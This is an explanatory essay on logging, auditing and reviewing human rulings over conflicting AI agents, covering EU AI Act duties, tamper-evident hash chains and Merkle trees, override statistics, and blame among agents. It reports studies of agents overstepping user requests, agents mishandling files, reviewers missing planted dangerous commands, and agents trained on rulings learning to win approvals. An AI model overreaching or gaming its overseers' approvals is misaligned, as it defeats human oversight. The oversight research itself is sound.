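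Articles 19 and 26(6) are also limited to logs that the system generates automatically, so they may not cover a reason that an arbiter types. A provider might argue that they do, because the system stores the reason without further human action. A deployer can avoid the question by keeping the reason as long as the rest of the record, subject to data protection law.

### Whether the law requires a record of oversight

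*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that ordinary logs can't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems share high-risk work. Such logs typically contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation and oversight that people failed to exercise. It proposes that logs also cover:

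- transfers of authority
- the system's declared role and its actual role
- the points at which a person was supposed to exercise oversight
- signs that the person and the system understood each other, and attempts to repair misunderstandings
- who owned the final decision

An ordinary log of the battery conflict could contain two commands, a block, and the input "hold". A reviewer could not tell from it that the operator had taken control of the battery for four hours, or whether the storm warning was on the screen. The argument is convincing as a criticism of ordinary logs.

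It is less so as a reading of Article 12. The article states what logs are for but, for most systems, doesn't list the fields they must contain. It requires logs to identify the people who verified the results only in the case of remote biometric identification. Lawmakers could have extended that duty to other systems but did not.

The general wording still covers some acts of oversight. If an arbiter approves every proposal within two seconds, the system may present a risk, and events that reveal that risk are relevant under Article 12. This supports recording approvals and their timing where they reveal a risk, but it doesn't support recording everything on the paper's list in every high-risk workflow. One of the paper's two examples, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, is also a weak test because no human arbiter took part in the conversation at issue. In that case, a Canadian tribunal held an airline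 responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice on fares.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) finds a better basis in Article 14, the duty of human oversight. It argues that a bare log may meet part of Article 12 and still be useless as evidence that anyone could have overseen a particular decision effectively. But Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, and *Agentic process evidence* points out that keeping a log is a separate duty. A provider could build a good override button without recording every use of it. The deployer still has a practical reason to record each use, because it may have to show that its staff used the button.

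*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a real company whose logging software let its developers trace each call to a language model. The logs identified the customer organisation but not the individual who oversaw the result. The paper counts this as a gap under the biometric rule, which applies only to remote biometric identification, but in a ruling record the missing name matters for any kind of system. Adding the name would have required changes to the login system and could have conflicted with privacy.

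### The logging standard

The law leaves the details to technical standards. The main one is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association, describes a draft in which routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight each trigger logging. For errors, the draft includes failed operations, escalation and recovery. Logs should also include user identities "where privacy permits".

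The trigger for human oversight partly supports the ICML paper, because the drafters also wanted people's actions in the log. But VDE describes the trigger as interventions by users or operators. If an arbiter approves a proposal unchanged, a developer could decide that no intervention occurred and log nothing. A reviewer would then see every override but no approvals, and couldn't calculate how often the arbiter disagreed with the system.

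ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for AI system logging, is finished or nearly finished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that it had reached the final-draft stage. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* still lists it as a final draft, but *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, already gives it the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026. The European version is due later, in June 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*.

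A separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to give providers a recognised way to comply with Article 12 and refers to ISO/IEC 24970. Smith reported in June that prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. Neither document prescribes the ruling record above. VDE notes that ISO/IEC 24970 imposes no fixed schema, so an operator can add the rival proposals and the options shown without violating it.

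### Hash chains and signatures

Anyone with write access to an ordinary log can change "hold" to "discharge" after an accident. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable, though it doesn't prevent it. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that Article 12 doesn't require tamper-proof logs, but argues that a log has no value as evidence if its owner could have altered it without trace. The article was written by the developer of a log-signing tool, who has an interest in this conclusion. An ordinary log can still be useful if other evidence confirms it.

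The basic tool is a hash function. The common function SHA-256 turns data of any length into a code of 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same code, a change of one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. If H is the function, *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the first three records and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, a hash chain grows like this:

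1. The program hashes the first record: *c*₁ = H(*r*₁).
2. It hashes the second record, joins the result to *c*₁ and hashes both together: *c*₂ = H(*c*₁ ‖ H(*r*₂)).
3. It continues in the same way: *c*₃ = H(*c*₂ ‖ H(*r*₃)).

If someone later changes the second record, *c*₂ no longer matches, and neither does any later value. But an administrator who controls the whole log can recalculate all of them in seconds. The operator therefore has to send the latest value regularly to somebody outside the administrator's control, such as a regulator or the company that supplies the other agent. If the recipient got *c*₃ at 19:00 and the log now produces a different *c*₃, someone has changed the log. The administrator can still alter entries newer than the last value sent, so if the operator sends values hourly, up to an hour of entries is unprotected.

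The outside copy also reveals when entries have been deleted from the end of the log. If the administrator deletes the third record, the first two still form a valid chain, and only someone who holds *c*₃ can show that the log was once longer.

A digital signature links an entry to a person. The arbiter's device calculates the signature from the decision and a private key that only the arbiter should be able to use. Everyone else can have the matching public key and use it to check the signature. An administrator without the private key can't forge a ruling in the arbiter's name. The arbiter should sign the decision together with the case number and the hash of what was on screen, since a signature on the word "approve" alone could be reused for any case.

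In CHAP's optional signed mode, each person or agent signs their own messages, so the central program that keeps the log can't forge them. A participant who replaces a key signs the change with the old one. Developers can use the chap-ag2 package to record a decision that a person made in another program, but according to its documentation, the log then holds no signature from that person and no record of what they saw. The package marks these entries so that reviewers can treat them with more caution.

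A dishonest administrator can also keep two chains and show one to the regulator and the other to the battery's owner. Each chain is valid by itself, so the regulator and the owner discover the fraud only if they compare their latest values. Shahid and colleagues recommend an external service whose witnesses do not answer to the administrator.

### Merkle trees

With a chain, proving that one ruling belongs to a long log takes a lot of data. If the log contains 1,048,576 records and an auditor wants to check the first, the operator has to supply the hashes of all the others, which total about 33.6 million bytes.

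A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, needs far less. With eight records, it works as follows:

1. The program hashes each record, which gives eight hashes, H1 to H8.
2. It joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four: H12, H34, H56 and H78.
3. It repeats this to get H1234 and H5678.
4. It hashes these two together to get a single value, the root, which the operator sends to the auditor.

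To prove later that record 3 is in the log, the operator hands over the record, its position and the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The auditor hashes the record to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678. If the result equals the root, record 3 was in the log when the operator calculated the root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records needs a proof of 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes. The operator can send the proof to a customer who disputes one ruling, without handing over anyone else's records. With a slightly different set of hashes, the operator can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's records in the same order.

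### What the proofs leave open

A valid proof doesn't show that an entry is true. If the operator misreads the forecast and types "storm due at 20:00", the hash and signature are as valid as they would be for a correct reason. Shahid and colleagues state that CHAP does not defend against two such cases, a person who approves something without reading it and an agent that invents a citation.

*Traccia* (2026) describes a platform that stores approvals, reviewers' identities and comments. The paper says the platform guarantees that the stored evidence faithfully represents the original interaction. The platform's hashes can show that the stored inputs and outputs haven't changed since it hashed them, but they can't show whether the program captured the right version of the screen.

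The time of an entry is uncertain for the same reason. If an outsider first received a root covering the entry at 22:00, the outsider knows only that the entry existed by then. The arbiter could have written the reason at 21:45, after the power cut, and set the clock back to 18:03. More frequent copies reduce how far an entry could be backdated.

An event's absence from the log also doesn't prove that it never happened. If the operator phones a technician, who switches the battery by hand, no program creates an entry, so the chain has no broken link and the Merkle root matches. To find such gaps, a reviewer has to compare the log with an independent record. If the battery's own meter shows 40 manual changes in a month and the log contains 38 rulings on them, two rulings are missing.

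Designers can reduce the number of gaps in the record. CHAP's specification requires that a change in a task and its log entry take effect together or not at all. An adapter like HearthNet's could go further and reject any manual command that doesn't include a ruling number. Decisions to do nothing leave no trace on a device, so the system should also number every detected conflict and require each to end in a ruling, a default or a withdrawal. The record would still omit conflicts that the detector missed or that employees settled in conversation.

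### Personal data and erasure

Records of rulings contain personal data about arbiters and often about customers, patients or residents. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand, in certain cases, that an organisation erase their data. But deleting a record from a log designed to reveal deletions looks like tampering. Shahid and colleagues list this among the problems CHAP has not solved, and advise against putting sensitive content directly into permanent entries.

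The usual approach is to store the full record in an ordinary database and only its hash in the log. The operator can then delete the record while the chain and the tree stay intact, because both depend only on the hash. A plain hash may still reveal the content. If a deleted record contained only the name of one of 50 operators, anyone could hash all 50 names and see which one matches. To prevent this, the program should add a long random number to the record before hashing it, store the number beside the record, and delete both together. Whether the remaining hash counts as personal data depends on whether anyone can link it to a person.

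After an erasure, an auditor can confirm that a ruling existed but can't read it. The operator can limit this loss by splitting the record. The proposals, the battery's charge and the executed command rarely need a name attached and can be kept for years. The arbiter's identity and free-text reason can go into a separate file that the operator deletes sooner. The right to erasure also has exceptions, for example where a law requires the organisation to keep the data or the organisation needs them for a legal claim.

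The division is harder when the conflicting agents belong to different companies. One company may hold the cost agent's forecast, another the power-cut agent's warning and a third the ruling. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that such organisations have no shared way to combine their evidence, which complicates their duties under the GDPR. Their contracts should set out who keeps which part and for how long, and who answers requests for erasure.

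### Monitoring the arbiters

Managers can use the fields that reveal a careless ruling to monitor employees, since the records show how fast each operator decides, how often they reject the system's recommendation and what happened afterwards. An operator who expects a reprimand for every override that turns out badly may start to approve whatever the system recommends. One who expects a reprimand for deciding too fast may leave cases open on the screen. Either reaction would make the record less informative, but experiments are needed to find out how often arbiters react this way. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that capturing reviews could overburden people and encourage mechanical approval.

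In Shahid and colleagues' law firm example, the partner blames a junior colleague in the permanent record for not passing the contract on, and the entry carries the tag "junior-escalation-miss". They recommend counting uses of this tag to guide training. The junior did not write the entry and may have had a good reason, such as an outdated client list. A fairer design would let the person blamed add a reply to the record, and would keep judgements of colleagues out of the tags.

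The law sets some limits on this monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 26* page explains that deployers who use a high-risk system at work must inform the affected workers and their representatives. An AI system that evaluates a company's arbiters from their ruling records may also be high-risk, because the Act's list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. The GDPR also restricts the company's use of data for purposes other than the one it collected them for.

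An operator can investigate accidents without giving every manager access to everyone's response times. The log can identify each arbiter by a code such as "operator 14", with the matching name in a separate file that only an investigator may open. The system can log each time someone opens the file, so that arbiters can see who has looked up their names.

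## Reviewing overrides and learning from past rulings

One ruling record explains one evening's decision about a battery. With a few hundred, a reviewer can check how well the operators decide and whether the agents keep having the same dispute. The reviewer can calculate five measures, each with its own weakness:

| Measure | Calculation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overrides divided by all rulings on a recommendation | Also falls when arbiters stop reading |
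| Agreement | Share of cases in which two arbiters choose the same option separately | High by chance if both approve nearly everything |
| Decision time | From display to ruling | Includes interruptions |
| Repeated disputes | Conflicts between the same agents over the same thing | Also rises when the detector improves |
| Outcomes | Result compared with what the ruling was meant to achieve | Known only for the chosen option |

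Two arbiters can agree very often by chance. If each approved 95% of recommendations at random, they would agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases, so an actual agreement rate of 92% is only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16 in this example, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

An overall override rate can hide problems with unusual cases. Shahid and colleagues suggest counting overrides by model version, type of task, policy, reviewer's role and tag. Many overrides with a "storm" tag, for example, would point to a fault in how the system handles storms.

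### What a low override rate means

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong and *s* the share of wrong ones that the arbiter overrides. If the arbiter never overrides a correct recommendation, the override rate is *e* × *s*. If a system is wrong in 4% of cases and the arbiter catches three-quarters of the errors, the override rate is 3%. It is also 3% if the system is wrong in 30% of cases and the arbiter catches a tenth of the errors. Errors get through in 1% of cases in the first example and 27% in the second.

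A high override rate is just as ambiguous. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues published a study of 157,483 alerts warning outpatient prescribers that a prescription might be unsafe, for instance because of an allergy or weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of all the alerts, including 78.0% of the kidney alerts and 77.4% of the allergy alerts. But the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides. Prescribers needed fewer allergy alerts and needed to pay more attention to kidney alerts, which the override rates alone would not have shown.

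According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans it submits. So they do disagree with it when they look closely, although a plan also contains more to object to than a single command.

Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, a program that screens commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

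Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no files of their own to lose, and the comparison leaves out how many safe commands each side would have blocked. Still, these limitations don't easily explain the low catch rate, because the planted commands were meant to be obvious.

What the arbiter sees also changes the override rate. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it built the file from data that the user had said must not leave the company. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

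| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | All requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 27% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 33% |
| Details, user's instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 40% |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 45% |

The rejection rate rose from 27% to 45% although the requests were equally dangerous throughout. A manager comparing two departments by this rate could conclude that one has a worse agent when its reviewers just have a better screen. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Rearranging that information may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the data are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

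Many organisations can't calculate an override rate. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their agents' actions. Some users have also stopped reviewing individual actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31 the approval request displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

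### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Reviewers can't see what would have happened under the option the arbiter rejected, so outcomes are an incomplete test of rulings, though they seem better than override rates. For example, when judges make bail decisions in many American courts, a program estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial, and recommends release or detention. The court can find out whether the prediction was right only if the judge releases the defendant.

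Judges often depart from such recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites a trial in which they followed them 70% of the time. To find out whether such departures help, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city where defendants come before judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges there decide on similar groups of people, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes:

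1. They took all defendants up to a certain risk score. Some judges had released nearly all of this group and others far fewer. From this variation, the researchers estimated how many would have committed misconduct if every one of them had gone free.
2. They repeated the estimate for many cutoffs. This gave the misconduct to expect if the program alone released, say, the 70% of defendants with the lowest scores.
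3. They compared each judge with the program at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone couldn't make a judge look better or worse.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average under the judges than under the program, a 15% increase. When judges overrode the program, 90% of them did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), has the same main results.

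Good and bad judges overrode the program at similar rates and for defendants who looked alike in the data, so a court could not have identified its best judges from their override rates. The judges differed in how they used information the program didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail.

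The estimates assume that the trend among real judges continues to the point where a judge would release everyone. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended the trend in several different ways. They also mention a parallel in medicine, where one study found that most departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences between patients.

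An operator of AI agents can learn about the effects of rulings by assigning cases to arbiters at random. If one arbiter keeps the battery in reserve on 80% of stormy evenings and another on 40%, comparing the blackouts and costs in their cases gives some evidence of the value of keeping it in reserve. If arbiters choose their own cases, a careful one who takes the hardest disputes may look worse than a careless one.

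### Screeners with a faulty score

Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate calls about possible neglect or abuse. From August 2016, a program gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 and marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, so workers needed a supervisor's approval to close those cases. An error in retrieving data made some of the scores wrong, which made it possible to see what people do when a program's output is incorrect.

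De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls. Workers investigated 66% of the calls that the program marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They also noticed many scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

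The workers had learned the job before the program existed, and they could read the underlying records, which were often correct even where the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that both helped, but they couldn't vary either one. Many of the errors were also small, and a recalculated score is still only a prediction. The result is good evidence that experienced staff can correct a faulty program if they have separate access to the facts. It is weaker evidence that new staff who have only worked with the score could do the same.

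This finding is consistent with the results for judges. The hotline's program had a data error that its users could spot, while the bail program was working as intended and the judges were trying to predict behaviour better than it did. People seem more useful for checking a program's inputs than for trying to make better predictions than it does.

Overrides can also favour some groups over others. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which the hotline workers reduced racial bias by overriding the program's errors. But *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black, and that racial gaps in release widened. A reviewer should therefore also compare override rates between the groups the rulings affect.

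### Sampling conflicts that never reached a person

These measures cover only the cases that someone reviewed. If a system handles 10,000 conflicts a month and passes 400 to an operator, the operator can't tell from the records of those 400 how many of the other 9,600 the system got wrong. The operator can estimate this number by picking some of the 9,600 at random and having a person decide each one afresh.

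Suppose the reviewer checks 300 cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, when a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n* at the same confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. At five minutes per case, 300 reviews take 25 hours.

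The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 2%. A reviewer who caught as few errors as Anthropic's testers did could rule out only error rates above about 7%. To measure the catch rate, the operator can mix in cases with known errors, as long as none of those decisions can take effect.

A random sample can also miss rare but serious conflicts. If storms account for 0.5% of cases, a sample of 300 contains one or two of them on average and has a 22% chance of containing none. The operator should sample these cases separately and at a higher rate. The list also omits conflicts that the detector missed. To find them, the reviewer can pick random ten-minute periods, read everything the agents did during them, and look for actions that worked against each other.

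#### Blind second rulings

Reviewers who know the first ruling tend to be influenced by it, and those who know the outcome may judge the decision by how it turned out. In a blind second ruling, another arbiter sees the case as it appeared on the first arbiter's screen, without the ruling, the reason or the outcome. If the two disagree, a third can decide. A disagreement doesn't by itself show who was wrong, but if arbiters repeatedly disagree about one type of case, it probably needs a clearer policy.

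The operator can also hide the system's recommendation for half of the sample. If arbiters choose to discharge at half power in 60% of cases when they see the system recommend it and in 35% when the recommendation is hidden, the recommendation is changing one ruling in four. The economist Albright measured such an effect in a natural experiment where judges received recommendations in only some bail cases. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

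Blind rulings can't reveal an error that the arbiters share. Two arbiters trained on the same outdated reserve policy will agree and both be wrong, so the operator should still compare rulings with outcomes where these exist.

### Turning rulings into rules

A company won't want to keep paying a person to settle the same dispute every week. Instead, it can treat a ruling as a precedent for later cases, change the agents' priorities, or train an agent on the rulings.

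#### Precedents in ADRP

The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP; Stone, 2026) proposes a system of precedents for disputes over purchases that AI agents make. It is an Internet-Draft by one person at SwarmSync.AI, which would also publish the list of approved arbiters. The draft expires on 8 March 2027, and the protocol still needs a 90-day trial. Under the protocol, code settles questions such as whether someone has altered a record. A panel of AI arbiters decides whether a purchase met the buyer's wishes, and people take over when the purchase exceeds $1,000.

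Each signed ruling goes into a collection indexed by order template, complaint type, verdict, arbiter and time. Later arbiters must look up rulings on similar orders and either cite them or explain why the new case is different. In Stone's example, a buyer's order doesn't name the state, and the agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon. The panel returns $175 to the buyer and leaves $75 for the seller, and the buyer loses half of the $25 filing fee.

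That ruling would set a questionable precedent. The hotel supplied the room that the buyer's agent had booked, yet it loses 70% of the price. If later panels followed the ruling, sellers would pay for most of the harm from vague orders, and buyers would have less reason to write clear ones. A rule that agents must confirm the state before paying would prevent the dispute.

The collection would also be hard to use in its first version. It identifies an order's template by its hash, so a search finds only identical templates. Stone leaves similarity search to the next version. The ruling contains only a hash of the arbiter's reasons, so unless someone also stores and shares the text, a later arbiter can see the 70/30 split but can't read why the panel chose it. Stone lists the collection's usefulness as an open question, to be reconsidered if arbiters search it fewer than 100 times in the first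 three months.

#### Changed priorities

Suppose an operator has ruled for the power-cut agent on 18 of 20 stormy evenings. Raising that agent's general priority would be too broad, because the agent would also win on calm evenings, when the owner may prefer cheap electricity. A narrower rule would reserve 60% of the battery whenever a storm warning is in force. The two rulings against the agent are worth reviewing before anyone adopts this rule, since they may show an exception it needs.

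The operator can first run the new rule without letting the system act on it. Shahid and colleagues call this shadow mode. The system records what it would have done, and people compare that with the actual rulings. In trial mode the system acts, but a person reviews every result. In production the operator's policy determines how much review remains. Their sample test for promoting a system to the next mode requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents, a person's approval and an override rate below a limit. The override limit is a weak safeguard, because tired reviewers who approve everything also lower the rate. Planting errors would show whether reviewers are paying attention.

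People may also be reluctant to commit to a rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. A second group first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

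Yan later recruited extra participants for only the second group, so the groups were not fully randomised, and the experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. It does suggest that a rule to "ask" doesn't settle conflicts in advance. An operator who drafts a rule from past rulings should specify what the system will do.

#### Training data

An override includes a corrected version, so it could teach an agent more than a simple rejection could. CHAP's intent flag helps with choosing the remedy. If the correction keeps the agent's decision, the agent may need a better template; if it replaces the decision, the agent may need a clearer policy or more information. Shahid and colleagues warn against assuming that overrides are correct, since reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent.

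Approvals are even less reliable. If the decisions of Anthropic's testers had been used as training data, 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have been labeled acceptable. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. For example, an operator who stops a battery discharge because of a storm hasn't ruled against discharging batteries in general.

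Training on rulings can also make the override rate meaningless. An agent that learns which proposals arbiters approve will get more approvals, whether or not its proposals improve. S5-SHB's score for smart-home agents has a similar risk if winning a conflict counts as acceptance. The operator should therefore train only on rulings that a blind second arbiter or a known outcome has confirmed, and hold some of these back to test the agent.

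### Consistency against copied errors

Following precedent lets owners predict how a dispute will end and gives two customers with the same complaint the same answer. But if the first ruling is wrong, so are all those that follow it. Suppose each arbiter is right in 70% of cases of a certain type. If 100 such cases go to arbiters who decide independently, about 30 rulings will be wrong. If all 100 follow the first ruling, there is a 30% chance that every one of them is wrong. The expected number of errors is the same, but independent arbiters would disagree often enough for a reviewer to notice.

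Consistency is therefore most valuable after several people have examined the question. If three arbiters decide a case blindly and the majority sets the precedent, the chance of an error falls from 30% to about 22%, and with five to 16%, provided their mistakes are independent. A precedent should also have an expiry date and a link to the rulings behind it, so that a reviewer can withdraw it when the grid, the prices or the agents change.

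Arbiters also need to be able to depart from the rule. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual facts as reasons to let a judge override a rule or program. ADRP's duty to cite or distinguish allows this in principle, but explaining why a case is different takes more work than citing the old ruling, so a busy arbiter may follow a bad precedent to save time.

Arbiters who know that someone will check their rulings may also start deciding in ways they expect the auditor to approve. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual decisions soon afterwards. Albright's results also fit the idea that a recommendation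 protects a judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. An operator who overrides the system and causes a blackout does not have that protection.

Requiring written reasons only for overrides pushes arbiters further toward approval, because approving is then both safer and quicker. The operator could also ask for a short reason in a random share of approvals. However, arbiters can easily write reasons after the fact, and even a fluent explanation may reveal little about how they decided. An auditor learns more about whether a ruling was sound by giving the same case to a second arbiter than by grading the first arbiter's explanation.

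## Tracing a harm to its causes in a network of agents

When several agents cause a harm together, an investigator has to work out which of their actions contributed to it. Courts and engineers usually begin with the but-for test, which an action passes only if the harm would not have happened without it.

Suppose three agents each draw 60 kilowatts through a power line that trips when the load exceeds 100. Together they draw 180, and the line trips. Without agent A, the other two would still have drawn 120, so the line would have tripped anyway. The same is true of B and C. None of them passes the test of being necessary for the trip, although nothing else was using the line.

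### Causes, degrees and shares

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2005 that handles such cases. To find out whether A is a cause, the investigator may first change what other agents did, subject to two conditions:

1. With that change and A still acting, the harm still happens.
2. With that change and A not acting, the harm doesn't happen.

If B draws nothing, A and C still draw 120 kilowatts and trip the line, but without A, C draws only 60 and the line doesn't trip. A is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning, so are B and C. Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that the investigator may hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. Under the revised version, no single agent is a cause. Any two agents together are a cause, because removing both leaves only 60 kilowatts, so each agent is part of a cause.

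Hana Chockler and Halpern had added a measure of degree in 2004. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on A, then:

responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here one change is enough, so each agent's responsibility is 1/2. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six voters on the winning side has a responsibility of 1.

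The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, instead divides a total among the agents. The investigator adds the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and notes which one trips the line. With three equal agents, the second one added always trips it. Each agent is second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3 of the total.

The measures differ more when the agents draw different amounts. Suppose A draws 90 kilowatts and B and C draw 30 each:

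| Agent | Passes the but-for test | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (90 kW) | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |
| B (30 kW) | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| C (30 kW) | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |

An operator can use the but-for test to check whether stopping one agent would have been enough to prevent the harm. Halpern and Pearl's definition identifies every agent that contributed. Responsibility measures how close an agent came to being decisive. It isn't a share of the harm, since the three equal agents' figures add up to 1.5 rather than 1. To split a €900 repair bill, the operator could use the Shapley value, which assigns €300 to each agent in the first example and €600, €150 and €150 in the second.

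All these results depend on which alternative the investigator compares an agent's action with. If each of the three equal agents was entitled to 33 kilowatts, it makes more sense to compare an agent's 60 kilowatts with 33 than with zero. One agent at 60 and two at 33 draw 126 in total, which still trips the line. A's excess would therefore matter only if both other agents kept to their quotas, so A's responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3, while its Shapley value happens to stay at 1/3.

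### Causing a harm and being to blame for it

An agent can help cause a harm even if its owner had no reason to expect one. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the responsibility that someone should expect to bear, given what they knew before acting. Suppose A's owner thought there was a 90% chance that both other agents would be idle and a 10% chance that both would draw 60 kilowatts. The line trips only in the second case, where A's responsibility is 1/2, so the owner's blame is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. B did exactly what A did, but B's owner had seen everyone's schedule and knew that all three would run, so that owner's blame is 1/2.

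The calculation can use what the owner actually believed or what a careful owner would have believed. If A's owner could have read the same schedule but didn't, the second version also gives 1/2. Someone who operated none of the agents can also be to blame. In the 5G experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the guarantees to phones added up to 120% of capacity. If programs had used those guarantees in full and overloaded a cell, each would have helped cause the overload, but the obvious person to blame would have been whoever set the guarantees. Whether that person also has to pay is a legal question.

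### Reconstructing the events

These tests work only if the investigator knows what happened and in what order. Suppose A starts at 18:00:00, B at 18:00:01 and C at 18:00:02. The line trips when B starts, so C never draws any power and isn't a cause. B still fails the but-for test, because C would have tripped the line a second later. But if C's clock runs a second and a half slow, C appears before B in the log, and the investigator could conclude that A and C overloaded the line.

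Messages can help put events in order without relying on clocks, because nobody can receive a message before someone sends it. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published a simple method based on this. Each program counts its events and attaches the current count to every message. The recipient compares its own count with the one in the message, takes the higher, and adds 1. If one event could have influenced another through messages, it has the lower count. But a lower count doesn't show that such influence was possible, since unrelated events can also have different counts.

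The investigator then has to connect each action to the request behind it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a typical chain in which a person or company gives a task to a coordinating agent, which passes parts of it to teams of other agents. If every task has a number and every subtask stores the number of the task it came from, the investigator can trace a command to draw 60 kilowatts back to the person who wanted a car charged. The trail ends wherever an agent hands over work outside the official channel. It is also incomplete if an agent merges two requests and stores only one number.

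With the order and the links in place, the investigator can replay the run by feeding each program the stored answers of the language models and tools. This reproduces what each program received, but it can't show what would have happened if a step had been different. To find that out, the investigator changes one step and lets the models generate everything after it again, with simulated tools so that the test doesn't send real emails or switch real equipment.

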